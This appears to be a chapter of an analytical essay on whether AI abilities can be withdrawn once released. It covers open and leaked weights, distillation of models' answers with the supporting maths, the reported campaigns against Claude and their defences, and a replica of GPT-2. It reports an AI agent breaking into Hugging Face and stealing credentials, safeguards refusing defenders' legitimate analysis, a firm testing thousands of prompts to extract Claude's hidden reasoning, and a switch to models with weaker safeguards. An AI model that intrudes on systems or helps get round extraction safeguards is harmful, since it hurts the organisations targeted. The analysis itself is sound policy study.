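After a leak, the developer can say that nobody had permission to share the file. It usually can't say this after an open release, because the licence lets people copy the model and pass it on. It can still remove its own download page and publish a warning, but anything further depends on whether websites and users choose to help.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is no way to roll back all copies of a model once its weights are public. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove it, but people who have stored it can keep using it or upload it elsewhere. A company that hosts a model can also correct a flaw for every user at once, while the publisher of an open-weight model can only release a corrected version and hope that people install it. Until they do, products built on the old version keep its flaws.

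Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. OpenAI hosted GPT-4o, so it could reverse an update that made the model flatter users. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

Three million downloads may represent fewer than three million holders, since one person may download a model repeatedly and some software does so automatically. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face's records, counts each user at most once per model per day to reduce this overcounting, and still finds 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Even if one in a thousand downloads of gpt-oss-120b led to a lasting copy, one month's downloads would produce 3,000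 holders, three times as many as in the worst row of the table above.

The same study describes a growing group of intermediaries that compress, adapt or repackage other developers' models. One of these, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4 per cent of downloads of models less than a year old between August 2024 and August 2025. DeepSeek, the largest original developer listed, accounted for 9.6 per cent. If a developer deletes its own page, the versions that many people use may therefore remain available. To remove those, it would have to find the intermediaries and persuade each of them to delete their copies.

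Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, say that open-weight models come with "no undo button". They propose that developers release weights only after showing that the risks are manageable, with stricter conditions for more capable models. This makes sense because the decision to publish is the last one the developer makes alone. But someone must judge the risks in advance, including those that appear only after users have modified the model, and these judgements will sometimes be wrong.

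### What takedowns can still achieve

A takedown can reduce harm even if some copies survive, because people differ in how much trouble they will take to get a model. The arithmetic is about a stricter standard, that no copy survives anywhere.

Casual users are the easiest to stop. Someone who wants to try a model out of curiosity or spite will often give up if the first few search results lead to a missing page. Bengio and colleagues describe removal from the main platforms as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but not to motivated ones. In the invented example, the criminal group spent $3,000 to run a leaked copy. If removals forced it to spend another $300 worth of time searching, its costs would rise by a tenth, which is hardly enough to change its plans.

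Removals also reduce the number of companies that will run the model for other people. A large model needs expensive machines, so many users of open weights rent access from a company that has them. Such a company can be found and sued, and often has a legal department, so it will usually respond to a credible complaint. If it stops offering the model, its customers must find another supplier or get the machines themselves, which can raise their costs far more than losing a download page does.

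A takedown affects businesses most. A company that built a product on leaked weights would risk a lawsuit, and its investors and larger customers would probably ask where the model came from. LLaMA's licence allowed only noncommercial research, so even licensed users could not freely sell products based on it. Licences have much less effect on people the developer can't easily sue. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence prohibited military use.

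However, law-abiding companies are the first to stop using the model, and determined criminals are the last, if they stop at all. Defenders can therefore lose access to a useful ability for longer than attackers do, as in Commey's model of restricted access.

The legal basis can be weak too. The notices to GitHub relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that protects websites from liability if they remove infringing material when its owner complains. If the user objects, GitHub waits 10 to 14 days and then restores the content unless the copyright owner has gone to court, according to its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*. An owner that files thousands of notices is unlikely to want to sue in every case. Copyright also may not cover weights at all, since they are numbers that a machine computes, often from other people's text.

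Copyright enforcement also depends on the developer, which may not care about misuse. A victim of the model or a worried government has no copyright to enforce. Platforms can partly make up for this by banning harmful models under their own terms of service. They can automatically block exact re-uploads by comparing a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the file. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so this works best against people who don't know that or don't bother to alter the file.

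### The case for copies that nobody can recall

Surviving copies prevent a complete rollback, but many users see them as the main reason to prefer open weights, because a model on their own machines keeps working whatever its developer, a government or a hosting company decides. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 within hours of an order in June 2026, and nobody could have taken a downloaded model from them so quickly.

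A month later, an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, stole credentials and gained access to some internal datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted AI models to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading hosted models, but the analysis required sending them large amounts of real attack code. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker.

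The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai had released in June, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours, while Hugging Face says such work usually takes days. The stolen credentials and attack data stayed within the company. It advised other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one.

Delangue told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, so he had an interest in drawing this lesson, but the refusals were a real obstacle during an attack. David Sacks, the adviser who had defended the June order against Anthropic, went further and argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones readily perform. Hugging Face itself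 drew a narrower conclusion and said that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

At the time, Hugging Face didn't know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Five days after the disclosure, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that its own model was responsible. The attacker had not depended on a downloadable copy, so taking every open-weight model off the internet would not have stopped the attack, and it would have removed the tool that Hugging Face used in response.

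Arguably, Hugging Face needed a model without a provider's filter, but not necessarily one that nobody can recall. A hosting company could offer verified defenders a less restricted service, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. That would have solved the refusals, but it wouldn't have met the wish to keep the data in-house. Such a service also lasts only as long as the provider and its government allow, as users of Mythos 5 learned in June. A model that nobody can recall is valuable mainly as insurance against losing access in this way.

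An open release can also protect companies from losing a model they use. Forlini reports that the security company Sysdig found ransomware aimed at trained models on corporate networks. These models are expensive to replace and may have no backup. A company that keeps the only copy of its model can lose it in one attack. If it used a popular open-weight model instead, it could download another copy, but it would still lose any private fine-tuning.

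*The Hugging Face hack*, from the think tank ORF Middle East, argues more broadly that any organisation connected to the internet may have to defend itself against AI agents, so spreading models that are good at security work is a security priority. Bengio and colleagues list benefits outside security, such as adapting models to languages that large companies neglect. Researchers also need to repeat experiments on the same model years later, which they can't do if the only copy has been retired.

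Once a model's weights are released, attackers as well as defenders keep access to it permanently. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model from February 2026. Opus 4.6 was far weaker than Mythos Preview at turning flaws into working exploits. If GLM-5.2 is at a similar level on that kind of task, attackers' permanent access to it does relatively little harm for now. Permanent access to an open-weight model that matched Mythos Preview would be more harmful.

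An open release also limits what later withdrawals can do. Once GLM-5.2 was on enough private machines, shutting down a hosted model could not make the abilities they share cost more than running GLM-5.2. Even a ban on open models would leave the existing files working. The Trump administration was considering such a ban in July, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*. Hugging Face would presumably obey it and give up its copy, but the next criminals to attack the company would have little reason to give up theirs.

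## Abilities copied through a model's outputs

A developer can keep every copy of its model's weights secure and still lose control of an ability, because other developers can train their own models on the answers its model gives. Companies routinely use this technique, called distillation, to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. It becomes an obstacle to rollback when somebody else owns the new model, because that model keeps working after the original is no longer available.

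### How a student learns from a teacher

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the technique its name in 2015. In their version, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score, z_i, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the *temperature*. Setting T = 1 gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher T spreads them more evenly. Suppose a teacher model completing "The capital of Australia is" scores Canberra at 6, Sydney at 3 and Melbourne at 1, and we ignore all other words. At T = 1 the probabilities are 94.7, 4.7 and 0.6 per cent. At T = 2 they are 77, 17 and 6 per cent. The more even probabilities make it easier for the student to learn that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne, which it could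 not learn from the correct answer alone.

Training then compares the student's probabilities, q, with the teacher's, p, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. A student that gives the three cities 50, 30 and 20 per cent at T = 2 has a divergence of about 0.16. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average divergence over many tokens.

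Outsiders usually can't do this with a hosted model, because the service doesn't reveal enough of its probabilities. They train on the teacher's written answers instead, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* on Interconnects. They start with a student, often an open-weight model that is already fairly capable, and collect prompts in the area they care about. They send the prompts to the teacher, save the replies and discard the bad ones. In the *Watermark Basins* (2026) experiments, for example, researchers kept only replies that didn't repeat themselves and whose final answer matched the known solution.

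They then fine-tune the student to predict each token of a saved reply from the tokens before it. For a prompt *x* and a reply of *n* tokens, y_1 to y_n, training lowers this quantity:

L = −(1/n) Σ_t ln q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

If the teacher's reply is "Canberra" and the student gave that word a 50 per cent probability, the loss is 0.69, and training raises that probability. The reply doesn't show what probabilities the teacher gave to Sydney or Melbourne, so each example teaches the student less than the full set of probabilities would. But the student's developer needs only the text, which every customer receives.

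Students trained without the probabilities may not lose much. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) measured what students of four sizes gained from a variant of probability matching. On a test of olympiad mathematics, a student with 0.6 billion weights gained 4.3 points and one with 1.7 billion gained 2.6. A student with 4 billion gained nothing, and one with 8 billion lost a point. Programming scores followed a similar pattern, though the larger students still gained a little. If this holds for still larger students, hiding the probabilities mainly hinders people who want very small models.

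The student doesn't have to resemble the teacher either. Ordinary probability matching is easiest when both models divide text into the same tokens. *ActionOPD* (2026) avoided this difficulty by training students on a teacher's decisions as an agent, such as which tool to use next. Models from Alibaba's Qwen family learned from a DeepSeek model this way, and the better of two teachers produced the better students.

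### From copied style to copied reasoning

In March 2023, Stanford researchers showed how cheaply a model could be trained on another model's answers. They had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers for less than $500, then made Alpaca by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on these examples for less than $100. In the team's own blind comparison, Alpaca's answers won 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. Stanford soon took its public demo offline because of the cost and safety concerns, but the examples and code stayed available, so anyone with the LLaMA weights could reproduce Alpaca.

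Later that year, Gudibande and colleagues tested such imitations more thoroughly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models with up to 13 billion weights on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and other skills, the imitators closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that their training examples covered heavily. They had learned to sound confident and well organised. Adding more examples barely improved them, but starting from a stronger base model helped a lot.

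A 2025 experiment had very different results. To build a model called s1, researchers selected 1,000 difficult questions and collected answers from one of Google's Gemini models, along with its *reasoning traces*, the working a model writes before its final answer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these for 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips. The model had solved 8 of 30 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, and after fine-tuning it solved 15. Making it think longer before answering raised this to 17.

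DeepSeek worked on a larger scale that January, using its reasoning model R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples and fine-tuning several smaller open-weight models on them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collects the scores of the fine-tuned Qwen models, which show that performance falls as the models get smaller. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions, and R1's size is the number of weights it uses for each token.

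| Model | Weights in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek also tried training the 32B model by *reinforcement learning* instead, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards the successful attempts. That version scored 47 per cent on the AIME, well below the 72.6 per cent scored by the student that had copied R1's reasoning.

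Several things had changed since 2023. The students started from much better base models, as Gudibande and colleagues had recommended. The teachers now produced long worked solutions, so an example could demonstrate a method as well as an answer. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so bad examples are easy to discard. The later results don't show that the earlier ones were wrong, because the tests had also changed. Gudibande and colleagues looked for broad knowledge, while s1 and the R1 students were aimed at reasoning problems. A thousand worked solutions can teach a model to check its steps, but they contain only a small part of what the teacher knows.

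### How much of the ability arrives

A raw score doesn't distinguish what the student learned from what it could do already. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) uses a simple measure of how much of the distance to the teacher the student covered:

share of gap closed = (student after training − student before) / (teacher − student before)

In that experiment, a model with fewer than a billion weights learned to summarise text. It closed 92 per cent of the gap with its teacher in getting the length right, but only 12 per cent in staying faithful to the source. A reader might easily mistake its summaries for the teacher's until checking them against the source.

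The same formula gives a rough estimate for the largest R1 student in the table. The base model's scores aren't available on exactly the same terms, so this estimate uses those of a close relative, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which scored 26.7 per cent on the AIME and 49 per cent on GPQA in the s1 tests. By this estimate, the student closed about 86 per cent of the gap with R1 in competition mathematics and 58 per cent on the science questions, which depend more on knowledge.

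Small data sets still produce noticeable gains. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained student models with between 1.5 and 4 billion weights on about 1,000 examples each. In the best run for one 3-billion-weight Qwen model, its score on a mathematics test rose from 39.8 to 53.4 per cent. The teacher in that run, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, supplied reasoning traces. The same student reached only about 43 per cent when taught by Llama 3.3, which supplied no reasoning traces. Each training run used two graphics chips.

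These figures slightly overstate how well the method works, because the researchers kept only the 19 of 24 students that had improved. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) also reports that some students ended up worse at a task than they were before distillation. A much stronger teacher usually helped, but not on every task. Lambert describes similar surprises and says that fitting a teacher's outputs into a training pipeline is a research problem in itself.

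Epoch AI estimates from patchy evidence that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar performance with several times less computing power, and that the saving can be much larger for a narrow skill. It doubts that a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities. A developer that withdraws a model because of one dangerous skill therefore has to worry about student models that learned that skill well, even if they are mediocre at everything else.

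In its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic says its own research found that distilling a leading model can make the student better at dangerous biological or cyber tasks, even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic's explanation is that general reasoning carries over. The report gives no figures for this, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. Anthropic also says the teacher's safeguards don't carry over. That seems right for classifiers, which run alongside a hosted model and so aren't part of what a student learns.

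### The campaigns against Claude

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to train competing models on its outputs without permission. It said it had traced the accounts through technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

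The US government soon took up the accusation. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment.

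Anthropic's September report names seven companies and gives counts for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges counted | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

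The total is about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February figure. In July, DeepSeek averaged almost six times as many exchanges per day as Anthropic had attributed to it in the whole earlier campaign. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, and the figures cover different periods, so the table is a poor way to rank the companies.

Not every exchange was used to train a student model. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers its replies, and saved at least some of those replies for training. The requests included passwords and police records, which reached an American company without the customers' knowledge. The report gives no totals for the other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime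 had bought conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax had set up a business reselling access to American models.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI followed on 8 September with a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It says DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Its strongest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, not just a supplement to it.

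Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. Among the models it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 are GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The original R1 had been public since January 2025, so it could not have learned from either, though later versions of DeepSeek's models could have. The advisory's list of models that Moonshot distilled also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download.

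The advisory also says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. But the only distillation case involving Fable in Anthropic's report is an attempt by Zhipu. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* argues that Fable 5 came out too late to have had much influence on Kimi K3. These problems are a reason for caution about the advisory's claims on which models were trained on which others' outputs, but they don't cast much doubt on the campaigns themselves, for which Anthropic gives its own detailed evidence.

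China's commerce ministry answered the next day. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, written for the state-run *Global Times*, that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that developers use around the world, including in the United States. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In July it had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models. The ministry has a point about the technique, but it said little about the fraudulent accounts, which are the main difference between what Anthropic complained of and ordinary distillation.

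### How much distillation explains

The effect of blocking distillation depends on how much Chinese developers rely on it. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the developers' work disagreed, saying it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both views appear in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

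The documents show that the practice is widespread and that much of it is done openly. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a large Qwen model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. But documents like these can't show how good the same models would have been without American data.

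Lambert doubts that copying outputs made a decisive difference. In February he judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter much, though he thought the much larger quantities from Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model. His main argument is that reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of a leading model's performance. During that stage a student model has to generate its own attempts, which takes a great deal of computing power that another company's answers can't replace. Saved answers are most useful for getting a model started in an unfamiliar area.

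*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise argues that losing access to American models would not greatly hamper Chinese laboratories. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects a temporary setback, worse for independent start-ups than for large technology companies with their own data. According to Just Security, the Brookings Institution takes the middle position that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories come close to American performance with far less computing power.

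Epoch AI offers the closest thing to an estimate. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage by several times without removing it. If so, the US official is probably overstating the case, but needing several times less computing power would still greatly help a company that can't buy enough chips. The scale of Alibaba's campaign also suggests that its engineers found the answers worth the effort.

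A direct test would compare two versions of the same large model, one trained with outputs from American models and one without. Nobody outside the companies has seen such a comparison.

### What the data costs

An illustrative calculation shows why distillation is attractive even to a company that pays full price. Suppose each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February count contained 2,000 tokens, and the teacher cost $25 per million tokens:

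16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

32,000 million tokens × $25 per million = $800,000

The cost depends heavily on the length of each exchange. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange because programming tasks can involve long replies. The table uses the same $25 price for data sets of several sizes.

| Data set | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples of about 2,000 tokens | 2 million | $50 |
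| Enough to distil R1, by Epoch AI's estimate | 4 billion | $100,000 |
| 16 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens | 32 billion | $800,000 |
| 16 million exchanges of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens | 160 to 400 billion | $4 million to $10 million |
| Alibaba's 151 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens | 302 billion | $7.6 million |

These sums cover only the teacher's answers. A developer also needs a base model, good prompts, machines for training and people who know how to use them, and may need to do a lot of reinforcement learning afterwards. But some of the accounts in Anthropic's reports used stolen cards or credentials, so their users may have paid much less than the list price. Even $10 million is small compared with the hundreds of millions that a leading model costs to develop from scratch, though the student will usually be less capable.

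C is the cost of the cheapest way to regain an ability. Its formula includes the cost of distillation, which varies greatly from one ability to another. Improving a small model's school mathematics may take $50 worth of answers. Copying a model that works for hours as a programmer would cost far more, and the copy might still be poor.

Collecting the data can also be very quick. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At 2,000 tokens each, that is about 6 billion tokens a day, more than the R1 students needed in total. If a developer took two days to notice such a campaign, the copier would already have enough data to train a useful student, at least in a narrow area.

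### After the accounts are closed

Closing an account stops new answers from reaching the distiller, but the distiller keeps those it has already saved. At roughly four characters per token, 32 billion tokens of English text take up about 128 gigabytes. That is a little less than the file for the 70-billion-weight model, and would also fit on a portable drive. The distiller can copy the text as easily as a file of weights and use it again whenever a better base model appears. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning for three successive versions of Qwen.

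A trained student doesn't need the collection either. Its weights already contain what it learned, so it would keep working even if Anthropic deleted every Claude model. Only the student's developer can withdraw it, and even the developer can't once the weights are published, as several of the accused companies often do with theirs.

A student model's outputs can then be used to train other models. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines that was trained partly on data generated by Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Thinking Machines was free to use Kimi's outputs this way, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of theirs to train competitors. If Kimi K2.5 had acquired any abilities from Claude, some of them may have reached Inkling without anyone at Thinking Machines opening a Claude account.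 The experiments in *Watermark Basins* also used one of the R1 students as the teacher for a still smaller model.

Closing accounts prevents the next transfer of abilities, which can matter a good deal. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, evidently because it wanted the latest abilities as well as those it had already collected. A company that loses access keeps the model it has already trained but must find another way to keep up with improvements to the original.

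### Keeping distillers out

Anthropic looks for unusual patterns in accounts and requests, blocks those it attributes to distillation, and can require suspicious customers to prove their identity. It also shares technical evidence with other developers and cloud companies. The joint advisory recommends similar measures, because a distiller can split its requests among several providers so that no single company sees the full pattern.

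Banning accounts has had limited success on its own. In February Anthropic described networks that replaced each account it closed with a new one. When Anthropic later shut a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. SenseTime's purchase of saved conversations is even harder to stop, because the buyer never has to contact Anthropic.

Stronger safeguards on one model can also lead a company that is distilling it to switch to another. Zhipu wanted to copy Fable's cybersecurity ability before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because Fable's safeguards interfered too much. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. If those models were worse at cybersecurity, though, Fable's safeguards may still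 have reduced what Zhipu's model could learn.

The most reliable way to prevent copying is to keep a model away from the general public. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it gives only to selected organisations. Restricting access works as long as every approved user can be trusted, but it also keeps the model's abilities from most of the defenders who could use them. Lambert thinks a leading developer is unlikely to stop selling API access, because the business is too important.

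### Making answers harder to learn from

A developer can instead sell access but reveal less in each reply. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already hide some or all of their models' reasoning and show only a summary or the answer. Lambert believes this is a serious obstacle to distillation, since data without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. One company's behaviour supports that view. It tested more than 12,000 requests to see which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but it used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

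Student models can still learn from a model's outputs when its reasoning is hidden. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, trained students on summaries from commercial models and found that the students still recovered some of the ability. Hiding the reasoning also prevents customers from checking the full working behind an answer.

The joint advisory recommends a more active defence, which is to alter replies subtly when a provider suspects distillation. Allouah and colleagues tested two methods. *Antidistillation sampling* estimates which words would most help a student to learn and makes the teacher less likely to use them. Their own method, *product of experts*, mixes the teacher's probabilities with those of a small stand-in for the student:

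p_released ∝ p_teacher^(1−γ) × p_small^γ

The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to one. At γ = 0 the teacher is unchanged. As γ rises, the teacher increasingly avoids words to which it assigns a high probability but the small model doesn't, since the student would probably learn most from those words.

The researchers tried both on school mathematics problems. They first trained an ordinary student, which treated all the replies alike, and then one that adapted its training to the altered replies.

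| Defence | Teacher's score | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Time to write a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling lowers the ordinary student's score by 23 points, but the adaptive student's by only about 5, roughly what the teacher itself loses. An honest customer would then get worse answers and wait nearly three times as long for them, while the copier would be affected little more than the customer. Some of the altered replies were also visibly damaged. One reply to a question about aeroplane seats kept repeating the word "raid".

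Product of experts is cheaper and leaves the reasoning more readable, but it also lowers the adaptive student's score by only 7 or 8 points. Allouah and colleagues consider their results a lower limit on what leaks, because a more determined copier could do more than their student did. A provider could spare most customers by altering replies only for suspicious accounts, but it would sometimes suspect the wrong people, who might never learn why their answers had got worse.

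### Tracing a student to its teacher

A provider that can't prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. It can put a *watermark* in the teacher's text, a statistical preference for certain words that readers won't notice. A student trained on enough of this text can pick up the same preference. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a test found the teacher's watermark in about 80 per cent of such students' texts, and wrongly reported it in a little over 1 per cent of texts from students of an unmarked teacher. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) designs its marks specifically to remain detectable in a student after training.

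Watermarks do nothing to prevent copying. In *Watermark Basins*, student models trained on marked replies did as well at mathematics as one trained on unmarked replies. Marked replies are presumably just as useful to the provider's customers, too. Watermarking also can't help with models that learned from replies generated before the provider added the mark.

Rawat and colleagues try to identify the teacher without any mark. Their method compares the student with an earlier version of itself, the reference. For each candidate teacher they take some of its writing, *y*, and calculate

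score = ℓ_reference(y) − ℓ_student(y)

where ℓ is how surprising a model finds the text, on average per token. If the newer model finds one teacher's writing much less surprising than the older model did, and the change is larger than for any other candidate, that candidate is probably the teacher. The signal appears quickly. In one test, a student's teacher was identifiable after 32 training examples.

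In the main test, the method picked the right teacher out of ten candidates for all seven real models, which were six official R1 students and a version of s1 trained on R1's reasoning. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, it got none right. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes distillation harder but also prevents outsiders from using this method to trace it. The provider still has the full reasoning in its records and could run the test itself, but others would have to trust its result.

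An accusation also needs more than the best match on a list of candidates, because the real teacher may not be on it. Rawat and colleagues set a minimum score for declaring distillation, then removed the true teacher from the candidates. With the seven real models, the test produced no false accusations. In a harder version, where they had also set the minimum without examples from the true teacher, the test identified the wrong model for 5 of 19 students, an error rate that would be a serious problem in a lawsuit.

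Rawat and colleagues also applied their method to disputed cases. DeepSeek's R1 showed signs of influence from OpenAI's o1 or from an early version of Alibaba's QwQ model, and the later QwQ-32B showed signs of having learned from R1. They present these results as preliminary, and one of them works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of copying its models. But if both results are right, QwQ-32B may have learned something from R1 that originated in o1. Even if OpenAI proved that R1 had copied o1 and persuaded DeepSeek to withdraw it, QwQ-32B would still have what it had learned.

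## Abilities rebuilt from published methods

A rival without a model's weights or answers can still train its own model to do the same thing. Retraining is usually the most expensive entry in the formula for C, the cost of the cheapest way to regain an ability. It is also the hardest to block, because a developer that withdraws its model controls very little of what the rival needs.

### What a rival needs

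| Ingredient | Where the rival gets it | Can anyone take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that the ability is possible | An announcement, a product, a rumour | No |
| The method | Papers, code, newly hired staff | Only before publication |
| Data | The public web, specialist collections, problems with checkable answers | Partly, since an owner can close a collection but can't recall copies |
| Computing power | Its own chips or rented ones | Yes, for large training runs |
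| Unwritten skill | People who have done similar work | No, but it may fade if nobody practises it |

Knowing that something is possible saves a rival from spending years on an approach that might never work. The original developer reveals this when it announces the model, even if it publishes nothing else.

Governments have tried to suppress methods that were already spreading. In 1979 the US Department of Energy went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The attempt failed, and according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the lawsuit drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of the guesses in it. Officials had also declassified a report containing detailed design information by mistake, and a student then found it on the public shelves of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory's library.

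Computing power, unlike a published method, depends on physical machines, so governments can restrict it through controls on chips. These controls affect a training run that needs thousands of chips much more than one that needs eight.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version. The company worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text, so it planned to release larger versions in stages and watch for misuse. It published a version with 774 million weights on 20 August. Two days later, two master's students at Brown University released their own replica of the full-sized model, which OpenAI was still holding back.

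*OpenGPT-2* describes how Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues rebuilt GPT-2. They took the published code of Grover, a similar model by other researchers, and changed its training objective to match GPT-2's, keeping most of the other settings. OpenAI had not released GPT-2's training text, but its paper described the source, which was web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The students collected the links from posts with more than three votes, then removed Wikipedia, non-English text, near-duplicates and anything shorter than 128 tokens.

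The researchers who rebuilt OpenAI's model tried and failed to get more details from OpenAI's researchers, and could not find out whether their filters matched the originals. Their model still predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the standard collections. They also published their rebuilt data set, so the next person to try would not have to repeat that work.

The training run would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, although Google donated computing. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), estimates that OpenAI's own run cost about $43,000, so the copy was no cheaper to train than the original. The students saved on research, since OpenAI had already shown that a model of this size and design would work.

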